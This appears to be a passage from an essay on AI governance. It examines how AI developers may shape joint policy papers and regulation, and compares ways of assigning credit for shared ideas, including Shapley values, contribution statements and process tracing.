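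How carefully a proposal deals with each subject may be a better sign of what a company most wants, because companies work out those details first. OpenAI published its plan for federal regulation eight days before Anthropic published its framework. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that OpenAI's plan specified the override of state law far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of the plan depended.

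All of this concerns texts that developers wrote alone. For the joint paper, the closest to direct evidence is still Markus Anderljung's remark that having many co-authors often weakens recommendations. He didn't say whose objections weakened the ones in this paper.

### Two studies of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers the rules to serve its own interest instead of the public's. Two groups of researchers have tried to study it systematically in AI policy.

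Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. They asked which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts mostly worried about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too much over others. The researchers then counted how many of the 17 had raised each channel of influence:

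| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: influencing which problems policymakers attend to | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influencing researchers and what they study | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: officials deferring to prestigious companies | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

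Joint papers could serve at least three of these channels. They can set an agenda, as *Frontier AI Regulation* helped do for the British summit. They also bring academics into partnership with companies and include information only companies have. Notably, most of the experts brought up agenda-setting and academic capture, which operate long before anyone drafts a bill.

But these numbers show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how strong it is. If 15 of 17 experts mention agenda-setting, it is a common worry among people who follow AI policy, but it might still have changed very few rules. Lobbying could matter more with fewer mentions. Seventeen experts are a reasonable number for finding out what kinds of influence exist, but far too few for ranking them.

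Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who studies the harms of AI, and her colleagues used press coverage instead. In their 2026 study, they listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. This evidence is broader than the interviews because it concerns particular reported events, and readers can go back to an article and dispute how the researchers classified it.

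Its weakness is that journalists choose what to report. They would cover a secret campaign but not a company scientist correcting a technical mistake in a co-author's draft. Finding an instance also doesn't show that it worked, since a company can lobby hard and lose. A count of 249 would be alarming if it covered a few months of lawmaking in one country, but much less so if it covered many years in several countries.

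Neither study shows whether a joint paper would have been different without its company authors. That would take a version they hadn't worked on, or a set of similar papers for comparison, and both studies looked at influence in general. Influence also counts as capture only if it is bad for the public, so a researcher needs an independent idea of what the public interest required. When Anderljung and colleagues called licences for the models of 2023 possibly excessive, they were either protecting the industry or correctly describing rather weak models, and counting mechanisms of influence cannot show which.

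### What staff and directors may publish

Companies can also affect the literature by deciding what their people publish. This influence is harder to see because an unpublished paper leaves nothing to compare.

Miles Brundage wrote that he left OpenAI partly because the company was so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he thought important. He also wanted to work on industry-wide problems. OpenAI offered to support his next project with money, credits for its models and early access to them. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because it might compromise his independence or people's belief in it.

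Brundage complained about the cumulative effect of review and did not accuse OpenAI of altering any particular paper's findings. He and three other OpenAI affiliates signed the July 2023 paper. If OpenAI reviewed it in this way, a company reviewer could have affected it without any co-author outside the company knowing. Authors can also learn which sentences will cause trouble in review and leave them out of the first draft.

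In October 2023 Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, published *Decoding Intentions* with two colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They described how governments and companies can make their intentions believable by giving something up. One of their examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude, which they contrasted with the rush that ChatGPT's release had set off among competitors.

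That November, The New York Times reported that Sam Altman had complained to Toner about the paper and had written to colleagues that it was damaging to OpenAI, which the Federal Trade Commission was investigating at the time. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended it as an academic paper. She later said in an interview that Altman had lied to other directors to try to remove her. The board dismissed Altman in mid-November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board.

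Altman had a reasonable point that directors normally raise criticisms in private and that a regulator might quote what they say. But Toner's main job was publishing analysis at a think tank, so her two roles were bound to conflict once she wrote about OpenAI or its rivals. The paper was published with the criticism in it, so nothing suggests that OpenAI changed the text. The dispute is more likely to affect the next researcher who sits on a developer's board and is deciding whether to include a critical example.

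An ordinary joint paper carries less risk of this kind for the outside authors, because they can withdraw. Their co-authors at the companies can't do so as easily, and the outside authors take on some of their constraints by writing with them.

### What developers contribute

There are good reasons to accept these drawbacks. Company staff know things that outsiders can't find out, such as how early in a training run a test becomes informative or how long it takes to secure a model's weights. Shevlane and colleagues could advise developers to keep other work ready for idle computers during a pause because several of them worked at companies that had those computers. Even hostile readers of Anthropic's draft bill liked the parts on security and containment.

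Company staff can also point out rules that nobody could follow, but their participation only helps if those who know a rule is unworkable say so. Outsiders and Anthropic's staff worked closely together on responsible scaling policies and still agreed on security targets that the company later called out of reach.

The most practical argument for involving developers is that proposals they support are more likely to become law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most pro-regulatory bills had made little progress, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. This suggests that outsiders who want their proposals enacted would do better to write ones that companies can accept.

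The same finding has a less comfortable explanation, which is that modest bills may pass because companies block the others. In that case, developers are offering outsiders a way around opposition that comes from developers themselves. California's SB 1047 suggests that both happen. Anthropic got many of its changes and then gave the bill cautious support, but OpenAI still opposed it and the governor vetoed it. Amodei now defends Anthropic's record on these bills as a pragmatic attempt to get the strictest rules that could pass, and says it drew criticism from both opponents of regulation and safety advocates.

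Developers also disagree among themselves, which gives outsiders some leverage. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. An outside author who works with one company isn't necessarily serving the others' interests.

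### How medicine measured the effect of sponsors

Medical researchers faced a similar question about drug companies, which pay for many of the trials of their own products. They answered it by comparing large numbers of studies. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) gathered 75 papers for *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Each paper compared drug or device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors.

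Studies sponsored by manufacturers reported favourable results for the product 1.27 times as often as independent studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable conclusions, meaning what the researchers said their results showed, 1.34 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions were less likely to agree with their results (a ratio of 0.83). There were too few comparisons to tell whether the two groups differed on harmful side effects.

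The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks could not explain the difference. A company can get a favourable result without breaking any rule of method, for instance by testing its drug against a weak competitor. A careful reader of one trial would probably miss this, and a careful reader of one joint policy paper is no more able to spot similar choices.

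To do the same for AI governance, a researcher would need dozens of proposals on the same question from about the same time, some with company authors and some without. People would have to score each for strictness without knowing who wrote it. There may not yet be enough joint papers, and "favourable" is much harder to define. A drug company wants its drug to look good, whereas critics have accused AI developers of wanting weak rules and of wanting strict ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (June 2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance, and by October advocates were accusing it of weakening the rules to protect its business. Researchers would have to state beforehand which result would count as self-serving, because otherwise any result could be called self-serving.

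Strictness is also a poor measure of quality, because a proposal may improve by dropping a licence requirement, whereas a trial that overstates a drug's benefit is wrong. At best, such a study could show that company authors move proposals in a predictable direction. Readers would still have to judge each change on its merits.

Think tanks could, with little effort, make it easier to see what developers changed in a joint policy paper. Since 2005, medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients, so that readers can compare the plan with the published result. Think tanks could likewise post the outline they had before inviting company staff to join, then publish it beside the final text with a note of who asked for each major change.

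## Ways of dividing credit for a joint idea

A published outline would show what company staff changed in a joint paper, but readers would still have to decide how much credit to give them. They could do this in at least five ways: find the earliest dated statement of the idea, count the authors by employer, ask the authors who did what, estimate what would have happened without each contributor, or use a formula called the Shapley value. These methods measure different things and often give different answers for the same paper.

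### Dates and head counts

Crediting whoever published an idea first is easy, and anyone can check the result. But this rule gives Anthropic sole credit for responsible scaling policies because it published a week before METR. It also overlooks private work, such as the licensing proposal Jeff Alstott sent by email.

Giving all the credit to the first person to publish may reward someone who influenced nobody. Suppose a student proposed recall drills on a blog that no one read, and a developer devised them independently five years later. The student would get all the credit for the developer's drills. Weitze's *Causal Attribution Bounds* (2025) sets out conditions for splitting an effect among several causes, including that a cause with no possible effect gets no credit. The conditions also rule out "last-touch" attribution, in which advertisers credit a sale to the last advertisement the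 buyer saw. People make a similar mistake when they give a developer all the credit for a safety policy because it adopted the policy.

Counting authors by employer shows how many people from each side were willing to sign a paper. Developer staff made up 62% of authors on the May 2023 paper on model evaluation and 33% on *Frontier AI Regulation* that July. Staff of OpenAI and Google made up about 25% of authors on the 2020 report on verifiable claims. By this count the 2020 report looks like the most independent of the three, although OpenAI staff helped to lead it. The count also gives every author the same weight. *Frontier AI Regulation* names some of its authors as writers, and 67% of those were developer staff, twice the developers' share of all its authors.

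### Contribution statements

Many scientific journals ask authors to state who did what. PLOS, a publisher of open-access journals, started in 2003 with a list of five main roles, such as conceiving the experiments and writing the paper, and expected every author to fill at least one, according to *Are research contributions assigned differently under the two contributorship classification systems* (2023). In 2012 Harvard University and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, led a workshop that began a common scheme, the Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT), which has 14 roles and has been an American national standard since 2022. *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)*, a guide from the standards body NISO, presents the scheme as a complement to authorship, not a replacement. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) cites a count of about 850,000 publications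 from 2024 that used CRediT roles, or 22.5% of that year's publications with full text in a large database.

A contribution statement based on CRediT roles would improve on the notes in the joint policy papers. CRediT has one role for developing ideas and setting aims, and separate roles for writing the first draft and for reviewing and editing it. Readers of *Frontier AI Regulation* would learn what the 18 alphabetically listed authors did. Contribution statements also discourage gift authorship, in which someone signs without contributing, and ghost authorship, in which someone contributes substantially but gets no credit. Some people who attended the 2020 report's founding workshop but did not sign the report may have been ghost authors.

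CRediT has gaps when applied to joint proposals. NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* define reviewing and editing as "critical review, commentary or revision" by members of the original research group. A co-author who strikes out a licensing requirement would have the same role as one who corrects the grammar. Outsiders who comment on a draft, as Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe did on the July 2023 paper, would have no role at all. CRediT gives a role to the person who raised the money but not to the foundation that gave it. Authors also describe their own contributions, and usually nobody else can check them. A contribution statement covers only the writing of one paper, whereas much of the credit in AI governance depends on who got the idea adopted. Think tanks should still use CRediT, because it takes only a few minutes and replaces notes that contain almost no information.

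### An invented example

An actor's *counterfactual credit* is the value of the outcome with the actor minus its value without the actor, so it takes adoption into account.

Suppose outsiders and developer staff could both work on a rule requiring developers to report serious incidents. The numbers here are invented. The chance of adoption is 0 if neither group works on the rule, 0.2 if only the outsiders do, 0.3 if only the developer staff do, and 0.9 if both do.

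- The outsiders' counterfactual credit is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.
- The developer staff's counterfactual credit is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

Each number correctly measures how much lower the chance of adoption would have been without that group. But the two numbers add up to 1.3, while the groups together raised the chance by only 0.9. The sum is too high because each number includes all of the extra 0.4 that came from working together (0.9 − 0.2 − 0.3).

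Counterfactual credit can also add up to too little. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each gets zero credit. He also imagines ten people who each reproduce GPT-2 and release it freely, where the first release does all the damage. The other nine would have done it without any one of them, so by this measure nobody is responsible.

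The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids both problems. It credits each contributor with the average amount they add on joining, taken over every possible order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | Outsiders add | Developer staff add |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, then developer staff | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Developer staff, then outsiders | 0.6 | 0.3 |
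| Average | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The shares now add up to 0.9. With two contributors, the formula gives each what they could have achieved alone plus half of the extra 0.4 they achieve together. Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus, and each of the ten people who reproduced GPT-2 gets a tenth of the responsibility for the damage.

The Shapley value is the only formula that has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, equivalent contributors get equal shares, anyone who would add nothing to any group gets nothing, and a contributor's credit for two separate projects is the sum of the credit for each. These properties are attractive, but they don't show that splitting the extra 0.4 equally is fair. Weitze argues that there is no single right way to divide an effect that several causes produce jointly, and that researchers should report a range. Each contributor's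 range runs from what it achieves alone to that amount plus the whole joint effect. In the example, the outsiders' credit is between 0.2 and 0.6 and the developer staff's is between 0.3 and 0.7. These ranges overlap too much to settle which group deserves more, even though every number in the example is known exactly.

### Adding a funder

Now suppose the outsiders can achieve nothing without a foundation's money. The foundation can achieve nothing alone, and the developer staff don't need it. The chances of adoption are otherwise the same as before. The three contributors can join in six orders.

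| Order of joining | Outsiders add | Funder adds | Developer staff add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, funder, developer staff | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Outsiders, developer staff, funder | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Funder, outsiders, developer staff | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Funder, developer staff, outsiders | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Developer staff, outsiders, funder | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Developer staff, funder, outsiders | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
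| Average | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.433 |

The developer staff's credit has fallen from 0.5 to 0.433, although they did the same work as before. The outsiders and their funder now share 0.467, up from 0.4. This is because the developer staff add 0.7 only when they arrive after everyone on the other side, which happens in half of the orders when that side is one group but in only a third when it is two.

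The answer therefore depends on who counts as a separate contributor, and either side can gain from being counted as several. If the funder is again counted with the outsiders, and the developer staff come from two companies that have no effect unless both take part, the developers' credit rises to 0.567 and the outsiders' falls to 0.333. Sempere found the same effect in a made-up vaccination campaign, in which a state government vaccinated 3 million people and a charity's reminders brought in another 500,000. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government is one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it is ten agencies, all of them necessary.

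The Shapley value lacks a property that Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, calls "irrelevance of cabals", meaning that a group should get the same credit whether it counts as one contributor or many. Since the Shapley value is the only formula with the other properties, no formula can have all of them.

In real cases, it is hard to decide who counts as a separate contributor. Open Philanthropy was GovAI's main funder, so analysts could reasonably treat them as one contributor or two. METR began inside ARC, and Paul Christiano could count as part of ARC or as a separate contributor. Holden Karnofsky worked on responsible scaling policies with METR and later rewrote Anthropic's, so he belongs on different sides at different dates. An analyst could deliberately favour one side through these choices without changing any of the estimates.

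### The debate among effective altruists

Much of the argument over these two measures took place among effective altruists, who try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. They have a practical reason to care, because a charity, its adviser and its donor may each claim credit for saving the same life. Open Philanthropy listed the problem of coordinating with other donors among the questions that might affect its grantmaking.

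Sempere's main argument for the Shapley value in 2019 was that people who each maximise their own counterfactual credit can make poor choices as a group. In the invented example, suppose each group could instead work on its own equally important rule, with a 0.55 chance of adoption. Both groups would choose the joint project, because their counterfactual credit for it is higher than 0.55 (0.6 for the outsiders and 0.7 for the developer staff). Together they could expect 0.9 adopted rules. If they had compared 0.55 with their Shapley credit of 0.4 and 0.5, they would have worked separately and could have expected 1.1.

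Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found the movement, objected that this works only if everyone is deciding together. If the developer staff have already committed to the joint project, the outsiders can join them for an expected 0.9 rules, or go their own way for 0.85 (0.3 + 0.55). Joining is better, but outsiders who went by Shapley credit would still leave, because they would get 0.4 for joining and 0.55 for going their own way. Ord suggested combining the two methods by counting only people whose decisions are still open and treating everyone else's as fixed.

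Sempere replied that people who treat others' commitments as fixed are easy to exploit. A donor could commit money early to a favourite project, knowing that others would then feel obliged to complete it. Similarly, a company could write most of a joint paper, announce it, and only then invite a think tank, which might accept terms it would have refused at the start. But Ord is right about a single choice made after the others have committed.

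Decades earlier, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984) against a simpler way of sharing credit, the "share-of-the-total" view, which gives each participant a fixed fraction of the benefit. In one of his cases, a hundred trapped miners can be saved only if four people all help, but one of the four could instead save fifty people elsewhere on her own. Her share of the miners is 25 lives, which suggests that she should leave, but if she does, she saves fifty people and the hundred miners die.

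Sempere answers that the Shapley value handles this case if the fifty lives are counted as her contribution to any smaller group. His method credits her with 62.5 lives if she stays (the average of 50, 50, 50 and 100) and 50 if she leaves. This works, but the calculation then needs to include what everyone could have done instead, which most attempts to share out credit for policy papers leave out.

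Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, raise a different objection. They argue that applying the Shapley value takes far more information than anyone has about aid and development projects. They accept that it can in principle deal with "lumpy" benefits, which arrive all at once or not at all. In their example, two farmers can lift a heavy rock only together. The first to arrive achieves nothing alone, but it would be silly to conclude that she is useless. Political and cultural changes are often lumpy too. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and then ended within a generation, once enough families had stopped.

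Nobody knows how likely California's SB 53 would have been to pass if *Frontier AI Regulation* had never appeared, because we can observe only whether a law passes. The formula also needs an estimate for every possible group of contributors, so each added contributor doubles the number of estimates. Counting each of that paper's 24 authors as a contributor would require more than 16 million.

The Shapley value also doesn't account for effort. In Sempere's example, a project needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. Peter hears about it and calls Anna, who supplies all the money and does all the work. In another version, Pamela calls Anna but supplies half the money and does half the work herself. If the call was necessary in both versions, Peter gets as much credit as Pamela. So someone who only introduced a company researcher to a think tank could get as much credit as the person who wrote their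 joint paper.

By 2020 Sempere was less enthusiastic about the Shapley value and warned against treating it as a complete theory of credit. He distinguished several uses for credit, including coordinating with others, rewarding people and dividing the proceeds of past work, and thought the formula worked poorly for social purposes. Weitze similarly argues that people making decisions should work out the consequences of each option directly, and that statements of credit are more useful for explaining to others what happened. On that view, a funder deciding whether to support a joint paper should ask what would happen without its money, including how other funders would respond, and doesn't need to calculate its share of the credit.

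### Tracing an idea through documents

*Process tracing* is a more modest method that checks whether an idea passed from one actor to another, without assigning percentages. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as "the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence" in light of the researcher's questions and hypotheses. For credit, the evidence is mostly dated documents and records of who worked where. Collier describes four kinds of test, which differ in what passing or failing shows.

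Failing a *hoop test* rules out a hypothesis, but passing doesn't confirm it. Timing is one such test, because an idea can't have influenced a decision that came before it. Shevlane's January 2022 paper on structured access therefore can't have inspired the API that OpenAI opened in June 2020. The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI passes the test, because it raised "central access" as a possible template two years before the API. That doesn't show that OpenAI got the idea from the report, since other companies were already selling access to models in this way.

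Passing a *smoking-gun test* confirms a hypothesis, while failing one only weakens it somewhat. Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy passes one by crediting Christiano and ARC Evals. That credit is very good evidence that Anthropic drew on their work before they published it. It is weaker evidence about where the central mechanism came from, because Dario Amodei recalls earlier talks with Christiano.

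A *straw-in-the-wind test* shifts the odds only slightly, whatever its result. Google's safety framework doesn't cite the May 2023 paper, which counts slightly against the paper's influence, though people often leave out work that their colleagues all know.

A *doubly decisive test* confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the others. None of the five cases has evidence this strong, such as a legislator's dated drafts showing that a clause changed to match a paper on the day a staff member received it. The compute threshold that *Frontier AI Regulation* shares with President Biden's order is suggestive but much weaker evidence, because two groups choosing a round number could easily pick the same one.

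To trace how an idea travels, Jacobs (2013), in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, recommends looking for an earlier source outside the decision, a route by which the idea could have reached the people who decided, and "carriers", people known to hold the idea who moved into the deciding institution. He cites Margaret Weir's study of Keynesian economists, who quickly found jobs in American agencies in the 1930s, but staff there changed often and the policies proved unsteady. The British Treasury kept such economists out until the Second World War and then followed their principles for about 30 years.

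The AI cases have unusually many carriers. Miles Brundage took the idea of assessing risks before publication from Oxford to OpenAI, and Jade Leung took capability testing from OpenAI to the British government. Jacobs considers carriers most useful if they stated their views before entering politics, when they had less reason to misrepresent them. Brundage did so in the 2018 report.

But an institution can choose its experts because it already likes their ideas, and Jacobs warns that experts chosen this way explain little. OpenAI may have hired Brundage because its leaders already worried about misuse, since two of them had signed the same report. Leaders can also pick the available idea that best fits their interests. Contact with an idea is also weak evidence of its influence. Jacobs describes research showing that many Chinese officials had spent time at Western security institutes before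 China became more cooperative on arms control, but the researcher concluded that the ideas they met there had not caused the change.

People's own accounts need the same caution. Politicians and lobbyists have reason to present their motives as public-spirited, and companies and nonprofits have similar reasons to describe an idea as independent. Amodei's explanation of why Anthropic let a third party lead on responsible scaling is unusually candid.

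The following table applies these tests to the five main cases.

| Case | First statement | Employers then | First adopter | Documented transmission | Changes on adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access | 2018, as a question for research; January 2022, as a general principle | 2018: 3 of 26 authors at OpenAI; 2022: one author, at Oxford | Companies selling access to models by 2018; OpenAI's API for GPT-3, June 2020 | Authors of the 2018 report worked at OpenAI; no document cites the report as the source | Developers kept the control and did not share it with a neutral body |
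| 2020 report (third-party audits) | April 2020 | 15 of 59 authors at OpenAI or Google | Nobody in full; OpenAI and Anthropic allowed informal outside tests by early 2023 | Seven people signed both the 2020 report and the 2026 plan for audits | Companies could still influence timing, scope and publication |
| Model evaluation, May 2023 | May 2023, though tests had already begun at ARC, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 13 of 21 authors at developers | Anthropic, September 2023; then OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Staff of all three companies signed the paper; Google's footnote omits it | No outside approval for risky training; political strategy dropped |
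| Frontier regulation, July 2023 | July 2023, though others had already proposed licensing | 8 of 24 authors at developers | President Biden's order, October 2023 | Same compute threshold; no acknowledgement known | Disclosure kept, licensing dropped |
| Responsible scaling policies | September 2023, after private talks from late 2022 | Christiano at ARC, Amodei at Anthropic | Anthropic, September 2023 | Anthropic's policy names ARC Evals and Christiano | Narrower exception at first; general promise to pause withdrawn in February 2026 |

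The documentary evidence is clearest for responsible scaling policies, where both sides credited each other in writing within a week. There is least evidence for *Frontier AI Regulation*, because laws rarely cite their sources. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier noted that rival explanations need not exclude one another. For responsible scaling policies, it can be true both that outsiders designed the scheme and that a developer helped start it.

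Process tracing can also show where a proposal lost an option, as Jacobs does with British pensions. In 1925 the government chose to pay pensions out of current taxes and contributions instead of building up a fund. Ministers had originally proposed a fund, even though they faced elections and a fund would cost voters more at the start. A committee of civil servants rejected the fund because they did not trust future politicians to leave the money alone. Jacobs adds that officials may drop an option because they expect their superiors to refuse it, so the order of events does not rule out an electoral motive.

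The same approach helps narrow down who weakened the American state bills. OpenAI's public opposition to California's SB 1047 can't explain why the bill had no licence requirement, because the requirement was already missing when OpenAI objected. The bill's drafters may have left it out because they expected such opposition. New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on unreasonably risky releases between June and December 2025. To find out whether developers had the ban removed, a researcher would look at who contacted the governor's office and the bill's sponsors in those six months.
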